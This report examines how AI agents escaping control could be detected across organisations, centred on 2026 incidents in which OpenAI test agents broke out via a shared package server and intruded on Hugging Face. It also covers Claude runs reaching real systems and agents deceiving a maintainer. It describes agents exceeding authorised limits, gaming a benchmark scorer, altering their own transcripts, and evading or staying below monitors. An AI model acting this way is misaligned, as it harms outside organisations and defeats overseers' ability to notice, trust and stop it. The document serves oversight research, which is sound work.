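# Signs of AI agents escaping control that no single operator can see

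## What is an ecosystem-level signal, and why does each operator miss it?

An ecosystem-level signal is a pattern that suggests people may have lost control of an AI system, and that nobody can recognise without records from more than one organisation. Such patterns can exist because AI agents rarely work within a single company's systems. One task may pass through half a dozen companies, each of which keeps its own records and has no particular reason to compare them with anyone else's.

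An *agent* here means a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts and reacts to results without a human approving each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, treats the loop as the defining feature, so a chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent. The *operator* is the organisation or person that runs the agent, can read its logs and can stop it. The *developer* is the company that trained the underlying model. An AI company that uses its own model to write its own software is both, but most operators are customers of another developer. A *trace* is any record that an agent's activity leaves, such as a log line, bill, payment, network connection or public post.

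*Loss of control* is harder to define. For detection, it means that an AI system is acting outside what its operator authorised and the operator cannot reliably notice, correct or stop it. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, reserves the phrase for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such systems, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It cites a scale from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that runs from deviation (some harm, easy to contain) through bounded loss of control (severe, difficult but possible to contain) to strict loss of control (permanent and maximally severe).

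The graded reading suits detection better, because a definition that covers only the worst outcome gives nobody anything to look for beforehand. But it is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that slips past one of its guardrails and a system that resists shutdown across the globe, as Bollinger and colleagues concede. It excludes deliberate misuse, because someone who sets an agent to steal passwords is in full control of it, even if it leaves much the same traces as an agent that has escaped control.

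### One order of stools

Suppose a furniture retailer runs an agent to restock oak stools. The agent has to find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate with a supplier's own sales agent and pay by card. The retailer's agent uses a model hosted by an *inference provider*, a company that runs models on its own hardware and answers requests over the internet. The software around the model runs on a machine that the retailer rents from a cloud host. Each party to the order ends up with a different record of it.

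| Organisation | Records it usually keeps | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer (the operator) | Reasoning steps, tool calls, inputs and outputs, if someone switched that logging on | What happened at the far end of a message, form or payment |
| Developer of the model | Training records and results of pre-release tests | The whole order, unless the developer also serves the model |
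| Inference provider | Time, size and customer key of each request, often the text too | Whether the actions in the text took place |
| Cloud host | Which account rented which machine, for how long, with how much traffic | Whether the program on the machine is an agent |
| Supplier's website | Address, time and page of each visit, plus whatever the visiting software declares about itself | Who runs the visitor, and why |
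| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and time | The reason for the purchase |
| Operator of the sales agent | Its own side of the negotiation | The limits that the retailer set for its agent |

Each row is a *vantage point*, a position in the infrastructure from which only certain traces are visible. Some of these positions may provide fewer records than the table suggests. Bollinger and colleagues note that enterprise customers of some model companies can switch off the logging of inputs and outputs, which would leave the provider with little more than times and volumes. A website can read an agent's identity from a request only if the software declares it, and the markers that Reid and colleagues describe for this are voluntary. Payment firms have gone further in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank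 and the card issuer each recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

Who holds the fullest log also depends on the set-up. An enterprise that builds its own agent in the cloud can keep a step-by-step record of what the agent did. If the agent is embedded in a software vendor's product, the vendor has that record and the client gets a filtered view of its own activity. This makes it less clear who the operator is, because one company can read the logs and another is responsible for the work. With coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the actions happen on the customer's machine and the reasoning happens at the provider. A model that runs entirely on its owner's hardware has no provider or vendor and generates no bill.

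### Three ways to miss a pattern

An operator can read every line of its own logs and still miss an ecosystem-level signal, partly because the traces are split between firms. Suppose a supplier's website is slow, so the stool-buying agent opens a trial account with a second cloud host and moves its price comparison there. The account stays open after the order is complete. The retailer's log records the sign-up as one web form among hundreds. The second host sees a new customer with a plausible company name. The inference provider sees the retailer's API key used from an unfamiliar IP address, which also happens whenever a customer moves office. Someone with all three records would see that the agent had acquired a computer nobody gave it.

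Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each organisation logs its own side, and nobody can join the logs across organisations. They propose a shared system of agent identities, a log that no participant can alter undetected, and records that each participant signs. They add that a signature commits the firm to the accuracy of a record but does not prove that the event took place.

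An operator can also miss a signal because its own share is too small to trigger an alarm. For example, sixty dental practices might each run a copy of the same appointment agent, and each copy might send two or three messages a week to an outside address that no practice gave it. If each practice's software raises an alarm only at twenty messages a week, none of them will raise one, even though the address receives about 150 messages a week in total.

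Lowering the thresholds would not help much. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter. Full logging also costs too much, in their view, so they recommend that firms concentrate on high-stakes deployments and learn from network monitoring, where recording one packet of data in a thousand is accepted practice. This is sensible advice for a single firm, but it makes a large pattern even harder to detect when each firm sees only a small share of it. If the sampling is random, an agent that sends 50 packets through a firm's network has about a one-in-twenty chance of leaving any of them in the record. A risk-based scheme would also watch deployments like a dental appointment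 agent least.

The remaining reason is that the pattern may exist only in how several agents' actions relate, not in what any one agent does. Suppose three grain merchants each run a bidding agent on the same exchange, and each agent is told to compete. One agent bids low on Mondays, another on Tuesdays, and the third on Wednesdays. Each merchant has a complete record of its own agent, and the weekly pattern is easy to see there, but it looks like an ordinary, profitable, permitted strategy. Only the three records together show that the agents are taking turns to win.

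Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which pricing agents on an online marketplace each learn that rivals match every price cut, and settle at prices well above the competitive level without exchanging a message. These sellers are more able to detect the problem than the grain merchants, because an agent's recorded reasoning may reveal this logic. In the example, a seller whose agent reasons this way has to tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If monitoring of the reasoning misses it, the matching price rises still appear in the marketplace's data.

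The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Joining records would expose the stool agent's extra computer. Adding up counts would expose the dental agents without any practice handing over its full logs. For the grain merchants, someone has to watch the whole exchange and know roughly what sort of arrangement to look for beforehand. Real cases will mix the three. The threshold case is the least clear-cut, because a practice that read every outgoing message would find its own two or three odd ones. It still would not know that fifty-nine other practices had them too, and the messages are alarming because so many practices have them.

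### When there is no operator

Unlike in the cases so far, sometimes there is nobody who could look. For example, a two-person consultancy might close while its agent keeps running on a prepaid rented machine and answering enquiries. The logs pile up, and no one is responsible for reading them. An *unattended agent* is one that is running, or can still be triggered, while no person is supervising it. Most unattended agents have an operator who is asleep or busy, but the consultancy's agent has lost its operator permanently.

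Reid and colleagues describe an extreme version, rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that a population of them outlives its task. They add that instances an organisation believes it has decommissioned may persist and keep taking actions that trace back to it. The organisation would still nominally own these instances, but nobody would be monitoring them.

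An agent on private hardware is a different problem, though it can look similar from outside. It has an operator, but only that operator has a log. Bollinger and colleagues, citing earlier research, observe that complaints from people who dealt with such an agent may be the only externally visible record that anything happened. The same is true of an agent without an operator, except that there is no one to ask for the missing log.

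### Tests, and logs that nobody read

An ecosystem-level signal is evidence of something a system has done. Developers and operators already test models before release, but a test gives only a forecast of what a system might do under conditions the tester chose.

Forecasts become less accurate once other firms' agents are involved. A tester cannot inspect those agents or run them in its own sandbox, so it has to build stand-ins that may not resemble the originals. Reid and colleagues add that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so every test needs many repetitions. Results also become outdated. A booking agent that passed its tests against a handful of rivals may, six months later, face dozens of them competing for the same slots. Testing is still useful, but a clean result provides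 little information about behaviour that arises only between agents.

In-house monitoring comes closer, and it is enough for many failures. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The failure was serious, but the agent, the environment and the evidence were all inside one company.

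In other cases, the operator had the evidence but did not look at it. Bollinger and colleagues describe an example from the CRUX project, in which researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent made up a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and nobody noticed until the team went through the logs afterwards. A software engineer interviewed for the study expects this to happen more as agents prove useful and people let things through "because they got lazy".

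A workable test is whether a diligent operator, with complete logs of its own and time to read them, would have caught the problem. Such an operator would have caught the invented phone number, so that case counts as a lapse of oversight and not as an ecosystem-level signal. The test is awkward to apply because operators lack the time to read their logs, but it is still useful because the two kinds of problem need different remedies. Sharing data between firms won't fix an operator's failure to open its own log, and an operator that reads every line of its own logs will still not find the grain merchants' rota.

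### Who sets the rules

Whether anyone could combine the scattered records depends partly on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can impose whatever logging it likes, as with an internal pipeline for insurance claims. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or as a condition of using somebody's platform. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, for example, 13 banks jointly improved fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping customer data to themselves. In *open environments*, agents meet counterparties nobody vouches for, on infrastructure that no single party governs.

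A federated system can therefore have a body that can observe the whole system, such as the marketplace with access to every price. An open environment has no such body by default, and no one has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to order a shutdown. An operator may also be in an open environment without knowing it, because a counterparty can induce an agent to continue an exchange on a channel outside the common framework, which the framework does not record. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape.

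The scheme is incomplete for detection because it classifies relations between agents but leaves out suppliers. An insurer may govern all its agents but still rent machines from a cloud host and send each reasoning step to an inference provider, so traces can be split between firms even at the tier where control appears complete.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and report that in mid-2026 most companies ran either internal productivity agents or narrowly limited customer-facing ones, and that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The more dramatic possibilities at the open tier, such as agents capturing the infrastructure they share, had a theoretical basis but had not been observed at scale. The tiers show who could act if such failures occurred, but they don't measure how often that happens.

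### Who can get at the traces

Bollinger and colleagues divide traces by how hard they are to obtain. *Open* traces are available to anyone with standard investigative tools. These include contributions to public code repositories, accidentally published access keys and entries in incident databases. Publicly shared chat transcripts, which the Loss of Control Observatory at a British think tank collects, are also open. *Semi-open* traces, such as a client running around the clock or repeatedly changing its identifier, are observable in principle but require access to a platform or a network. *Closed* traces include a model provider's internal logs and the record of which files a program opened on its machine. Obtaining them requires inside access, a legal order or physical presence.

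Traces that reveal more are visible to fewer people. For example, all three records that would expose the stool agent's second computer are closed. One of the study's interviewees thought voluntary sharing of such data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic route. The boundaries between the tiers are also unclear in places. The study lists connections to inference providers as the primary open-source signal, but observing someone else's connections requires network access, which makes them semi-open by the study's own definition.

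The access tiers and much of this field's vocabulary come from this one study. Five authors at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce spent twelve weeks on it alongside other work. They reviewed literature on open-source investigation, cyber threat intelligence, AI safety and technology governance, then held 14 semi-structured interviews with practitioners from those fields. The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, so they could use what people said but not name them. AI tools helped with transcription and thematic analysis.

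The study calls its result exploratory, and some parts rest on little evidence. The chapter with the access tiers draws on published work and four interviews. Its often-repeated judgement that traffic to inference providers is the most reliable thing to monitor is a quotation from one cybersecurity director. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from humans by technical traces, and would watch for harmful behaviour regardless of who or what is behind it. The literature is also biased because engineers wrote most of it for other engineers, so it describes which traces a system could produce but seldom how long anyone keeps them.

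The authors also had not tested the scheme on a real case, because they believed nobody had yet confirmed one. They published on 23 June 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

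## Who saw what in the agent incidents of 2026?

Hugging Face runs a website where people store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its production systems, and the company could not tell whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software and did not know the agents had got out of the test. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

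The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server from which they installed software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents used this server as a message board, reached the internet through it and looked for material about their tasks at Hugging Face. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, did the rest. The benchmark was part of the cause. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those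 198.

### The sequence of events

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July. A fuller timeline followed on 27 July, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints its summary. OpenAI (2026) made a first statement on 21 July and extended it a week later. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results and came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Together, these accounts give the following sequence.

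| Date (2026) | Who | What they held | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | One team's observation of message-board activity and internet access | Disallowed behaviour in a research run |
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert about odd network traffic in the research environment | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI | A crashed package server, with signs that someone had taken administrator rights | Responders rebuilt the server; the leaders responsible for incidents did not see what the message board meant |
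| 13 July | Hugging Face | Weak warning signs from several of its own systems | An intruder was inside; Hugging Face cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded events | An autonomous agent system was responsible; model and owner unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's notice, and its own agents' transcripts, which nobody had connected with it | OpenAI might be an affected customer |
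| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual activity in its research systems | An ExploitGym run was misbehaving; no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20–21 July | Both companies | Overlapping sets of stolen credentials | There was one incident; OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions, rebuilt with logs from an outside machine | The route, the timing and a probable aim |
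| By 28 July | Modal, a cloud company | Knowledge that a customer had left a service open to anyone | The agents had used that customer's machine |
| By 28 July | Other services whose accounts the agents had entered | Logs of individual accounts | OpenAI was still notifying the owners |
| 29 July–26 August | METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack |
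| 26 August | OpenAI | Its own logs back to April, and Hugging Face's findings | Some early signals could have triggered an earlier response |

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came from later activity inside OpenAI's own network, which by OpenAI's account played no part in the break-in. The agents had lost their access to Hugging Face six days before the alert. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI recognised what had happened when Hugging Face replied about the credentials. That is consistent with Hugging Face's own account, reported in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), that it learned only that week who was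 responsible.

### What it took more than one company to establish

The clearest example is the evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in. Stolen credentials can change hands, so this match alone did not rule out two separate thieves. But Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package server, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

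The attack route was also a joint finding. When the first two accounts appeared, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* described their attack paths as materially different. Each company had mostly described the part it could see. OpenAI explained how the agents had left its test environment, and Hugging Face explained how someone had entered its systems.

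A machine that a customer had rented from Modal sat between the two, and the agents used it as a base from 9 July. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. It used them to rebuild the 17,600 actions, which it then matched with its own records. Without the logs, it would have had to work backwards from the effects on its servers. Modal's technology chief confirmed the customer's involvement on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The companies took another day to agree on what had happened there. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face amended its timeline on 29 July to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform.

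Hugging Face could not have counted the agents. The extracts from its timeline in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe "the agent" in the singular, starting from scratch in each short-lived environment, rebuilding its tools and carrying on. Wijk and colleagues saw the other side of the same activity, where about 700 agents shared credentials and methods on a message board. So at least part of what looked to Hugging Face like one persistent intruder with a good memory was many agents sharing information. Only OpenAI had the records to tell the difference, and it could do so without anyone else's help.

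The agents' motive is harder to settle. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This reading seems better, because many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, and looking for stolen solutions would be of little use if none existed. Still, some agents may well have wanted answers. OpenAI also had the transcripts but described the aim differently, which shows that even very full logs can leave the motive in dispute.

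Hugging Face had better records than OpenAI for assessing damage. OpenAI's transcripts show what the agents received, but not whether anyone had tampered with the public models on the site or whether a given credential still worked the next day. Hugging Face checked its public models and software supply chain and found no tampering. It concluded that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym and another cybersecurity benchmark.

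Because Hugging Face is an outside company, its server records can also help check an agent's transcript of the same event, which the agent may have edited. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. The alterations they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed others. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding unless the two describe different records.

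### Impossible to see, or merely unwatched?

All the agents belonged to one operator, OpenAI, and their message board was on its own server. The intrusion was mostly a lapse of oversight, judged by whether a diligent operator would have caught the problem in its own logs. Agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board on 11 July, within half an hour of obtaining them. Anyone at OpenAI who had read the board that morning would have known, without any information from Hugging Face, that its agents were inside another company's systems.

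OpenAI also had warnings. Metz and Stone stress in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed the internet access as early as late May. The alert of 27 June is more telling, because the responders correctly identified the evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board, but still let the run continue. After the server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

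OpenAI now has automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning, and it claims that these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI was judging its own new system and already knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the failure in June was a failure to act on an alert. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

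"Merely unwatched" understates how much work watching the agents would have taken. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in these experiments. METR's three investigators needed six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of model use to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, even though they knew which week to look at. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Nobody could have read everything as it happened, but OpenAI did not need to, because the board gathered the important material in one place and OpenAI's staff had already found it twice.

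Some of the agents' activity was out of OpenAI's sight, or out of everyone's. On 26 May, agents from a separate research run found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and used them to create a repository. To Hugging Face, this would have looked like ordinary activity by an account holder. OpenAI has found no link between that run and the July break-in, but Hugging Face had by then held traces of OpenAI's agents for weeks with no way of recognising them. The agents also passed material through public text-sharing sites, screenshot services and other small web tools. Each of these services would have logged a few anonymous requests and had no reason to examine them closely.

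OpenAI could have seen the break-in but wasn't watching. Hugging Face could tell that an automated intruder was present, but it needed someone else's records to learn anything more. Under a definition based only on what the operator could have seen, the case counts as a lapse. That is right about blame, but it leaves out what the company under attack could see.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by WTOP News, objects to saying that an AI went rogue, because people chose to switch off the safeguards and the system followed its prompt. He is right about the choice, but OpenAI authorised an attack only on practice targets inside a test, and for over a week it did not notice that the agents had attacked another company. The case therefore meets the first half of the definition of loss of control and the part of the second half about noticing. Stopping the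 agents was less of a problem. OpenAI's responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, although the last known copy of the experimental model's family ran until 29 July. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, places this incident and the Anthropic and AI Security Institute cases below at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental compromise of control).

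### If OpenAI had not come forward

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It thought the model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one (which anybody can download and run) with no restrictions. Both suggest a criminal with a new tool, and Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. It had correctly worked out from behaviour alone that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but it had no evidence that the system's owner had lost control of it.

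A determined investigation might still have reached OpenAI. Hugging Face had the address of OpenAI's package server in its evidence, but has not made clear whether anyone there recognised it before 20 July. The choice of datasets was also a clue, because few thieves who break into a large AI platform take the answers to a benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a trial mode that changes nothing, which he took as a sign that they weren't trying to break things. A careful human intruder might do the same, so this proves little on its own.

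Even with OpenAI's address, Hugging Face could not have told whether the attack came from an employee acting deliberately, an outsider who had taken over a machine at OpenAI, or a test that had escaped OpenAI's control. It would have needed records of what OpenAI had authorised and what its agents were trying to do, which only OpenAI had. A court or a police force could have demanded those records, provided it knew what to ask for and OpenAI had kept them. The public would probably have learned of an unsolved intrusion by AI, perhaps connected to a well-known laboratory, but would not have learned of the 1,200 agents or the warnings since May.

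OpenAI's discovery also depended partly on luck. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the break-in, or hadn't disclosed it, OpenAI would have found stolen credentials on 20 July and would still have had to work out what its agents had done with them. Its transcripts contained the answer, so it might have worked this out alone, but later. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. Hugging Face's monitoring combined many weak signals across its systems, and a less well-defended victim might have had nothing to disclose on 16 July.

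OpenAI's openness also had limits. It set the dates for METR and Redwood's investigation, supplied the transcripts, and could redact any non-public information. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and the seventh added at OpenAI's request. Wijk and colleagues say they found the data nearly complete and that, apart from redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. Their remit excluded events before 26 June and after 13 July, as well as OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

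In its July update, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. OpenAI's running record, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, has entries up to September and still describes Hugging Face as the most severe case of its kind. In it, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem but now regards it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An outside investigator with evidence only of the intrusion would probably have concluded that it was mainly a security problem.

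### Who noticed first in other cases

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, but in Anthropic's incidents the developer noticed first. In late July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which its model Claude had reached the real internet and got into the systems of outside organisations. The six runs affected three organisations in total, and the earliest dated from April. Only about one run in 23,500 was involved, so spot checks would very likely have missed them. In one case, software that Claude had published ran on fifteen real computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. IST mentions no complaint from any of the victims.

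Detecting the Anthropic cases came closer to requiring two organisations' records than detecting the Hugging Face intrusion did. An outside partner ran the test environment. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A reviewer who believed the instructions would have taken a break-in for success in an exercise, and would have needed to know the state of the partner's network to recognise it as an attack on a real company. The transcripts did contain hints. In one, Claude reasoned that the action would be "not okay, and surely not the intended solution" on the real internet, then decided that its surroundings were staged and went ahead. Anthropic eventually found the cases in its own runs, so joining the two organisations' records would have made discovery quicker and easier but was not strictly necessary.

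The Meta and Google cases both involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular. If the same fault affected both clients' tests, Irregular could recognize a pattern where each client would see only a single puzzling result. To do so, it would have to compare results across clients, which its contracts may not permit. It is unclear whether Irregular or its clients noticed first. IST does not name Anthropic's partner, so its account does not settle whether the Anthropic cases also involved Irregular.

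In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an outsider who maintains a real open-source project caught the most serious attempt. An agent tried to get malicious code into the project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who saw through the attempt and refused the code. The institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. IST counted 17 unsanctioned actions by the agents, 15 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

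This maintainer had no logs from the institute but rejected the proposal because the proposal itself looked suspicious. An outsider can stop an agent without knowing that it is one. But a maintainer who rejects bad code from a stranger has no particular reason to report it as a possible loss of control, because projects also get plenty of bad code from people. The institute used its records to document the refused contribution as an agent incident, which it published on 4 August.

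Australia's government was told on 10 September that an agent had accessed the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, 84 days earlier. Someone else had evidently noticed first. The portal's own records had either missed the access or contained nothing that made it look wrong, which is quite possible if the agent's requests resembled those of a normal visitor. It is unclear from the two dates how much of the delay was spent discovering the access and how much was spent deciding to report it.

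## What can be learned from agents interacting across platforms?

Some possible signs of lost control exist only between agents, as the rota existed only between the grain merchants. Researchers repeatedly discuss four such patterns: channels that nobody set up, actions that coincide, instructions or code that pass from agent to agent, and capability or resources that become concentrated in a few agents. All four also have ordinary causes, so an observer learns very little from them without ruling those causes out.

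### Four patterns and their ordinary causes

The message board that OpenAI's agents made out of a package server in July 2026 is the best-documented channel that agents built without being asked. But agents also build channels when someone asks them to make contact. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents were told to interact with agents elsewhere. They created a code repository as a meeting point, added files that other agents could read automatically, and revised its conventions when contact with outside agents went badly. To an outsider this would look much like the board at OpenAI, because in both cases agents converse in a place meant for storing software. Traffic records don't show that the operators had allowed one and not the other. Ordinary delegation leaves similar traces, since an agent that splits a job among several others needs somewhere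 to put the files.

Agents can also act at the same time without contacting each other, because they run on the same model, received the same prompt or read the same news. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a seller cuts its price slightly and a whole population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller. Timing can sometimes separate a common trigger from coordination. If forty purchasing agents leave a supplier two minutes after it announces a price rise, the announcement explains it. If they leave two minutes before the announcement, they had some other source in common, which is worth identifying.

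Instructions can spread between agents when a text addresses any agent that reads it and some of those agents obey and pass it on. Each organisation involved sees only something slightly odd, such as an unexpected request. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. These figures don't measure how many agents complied.

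Agents can also repeat the same text simply because they read the same instructions. Moltbook's own set-up file included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today", and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found talk of "my human" in 17.2% of early content. One way to tell whether agents are passing a text on is to check whether each had read an earlier copy before posting its own. If they are, every agent after the first should have done so, whereas if they all took the text from the same file, some copies will come from agents that had not. A forum's public pages show who posted but not who read, so only its owner could run this check properly.

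The last pattern is the most speculative. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that many agents of modest ability could together reach human-level general competence, with a tightly connected core of agents doing most of the work. But an ordinary coordinating agent that assigns subtasks to specialists would look the same on a diagram. Popularity also concentrates without any plan. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Tomašev and colleagues would look for sudden jumps in a group's problem-solving ability, especially alongside growing resources and closer coordination. However, a firm would produce most of these signs if it moved its agents to a better model and rented more machines in the same week.

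### Mapping who contacts whom

An observer can look for these patterns by drawing a graph in which each agent is a point and each contact is a line between two points. Each line has a direction, a time and a weight for how often the contact happens. The observer first works out what is normal, such as how many partners an agent usually has and how many agents usually handle one job. The observer then searches for departures from that: closed loops, agents that an unusual share of routes pass through, and groups whose members contact one another far more than they contact anyone else. Someone then has to investigate what caused these departures.

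*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an invented case of 45 customer-service agents under three separate monitoring systems. Planners expect one agent to resolve 85% of requests, two agents to share 13%, and the remaining 2% to need three or more. In the combined records, single agents resolve only 67%, and 18% of requests loop between departments. None of the three systems detects the loops, because each monitors only part of them. Because the case is invented, it illustrates the method but doesn't test it. The fault is also an ordinary design error, which suggests that most loops found this way will be too.

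A map of which agents are in contact does not show what they are doing. *GroupGuard* (2026) labels each link in the map as support, questioning or plain information, so that a monitor can look for agents that support one another unusually often. It then tests the suspects with decoys and cuts off those that fail. The labels make the map far more useful for finding collusion, but applying them requires reading the messages, which most outside observers cannot do.

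A map of agent interactions also depends on what counts as a link. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) maps Moltbook in two ways, first by linking agents that took part in the same discussions and then by linking each commenter to the agent it commented on. The first map can link two agents that never interacted directly. The set of agents also keeps changing, because operators delete, restart and copy agents, and agents start helpers of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that methods built for human social networks will need extending for this reason. They also expect capable agents to stay just below any alarm threshold the agents know about, so they propose keeping the thresholds secret and changing them.

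Most methods for learning from agents' interactions across platforms are still proposals. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents a detailed design for an economy of agents. The design monitors single agents and pairs of agents, but the paper acknowledges that it has no way to analyse the network as a whole.

### Control charts for a population of agents

A contact map can stay the same while the agents on it change their behaviour. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, approach this with a tool from factory quality control. A control chart plots a measurement over time with limits above and below its usual value, and a reading outside the limits sets off an alarm. Their version has four steps:

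1. Put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals, and turn each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers get similar numbers.
2. Measure the distance between the answers of every pair of agents, and between each agent's answers now and earlier. Use the distances to place every agent, at every moment, as a point in one shared space.
3. Compare the whole cloud of points at each moment with the clouds at other moments, and reduce the result to a single reading per moment, S(t), which describes the state of the system.
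4. Take the mean m and standard deviation s of the readings over a reference period, and raise an alarm whenever |S(t) − m| > k × s.

k sets the sensitivity. With k = 3 and normally distributed data, about 0.27% of readings cause a false alarm, so a system checked every hour would produce one about every two weeks.

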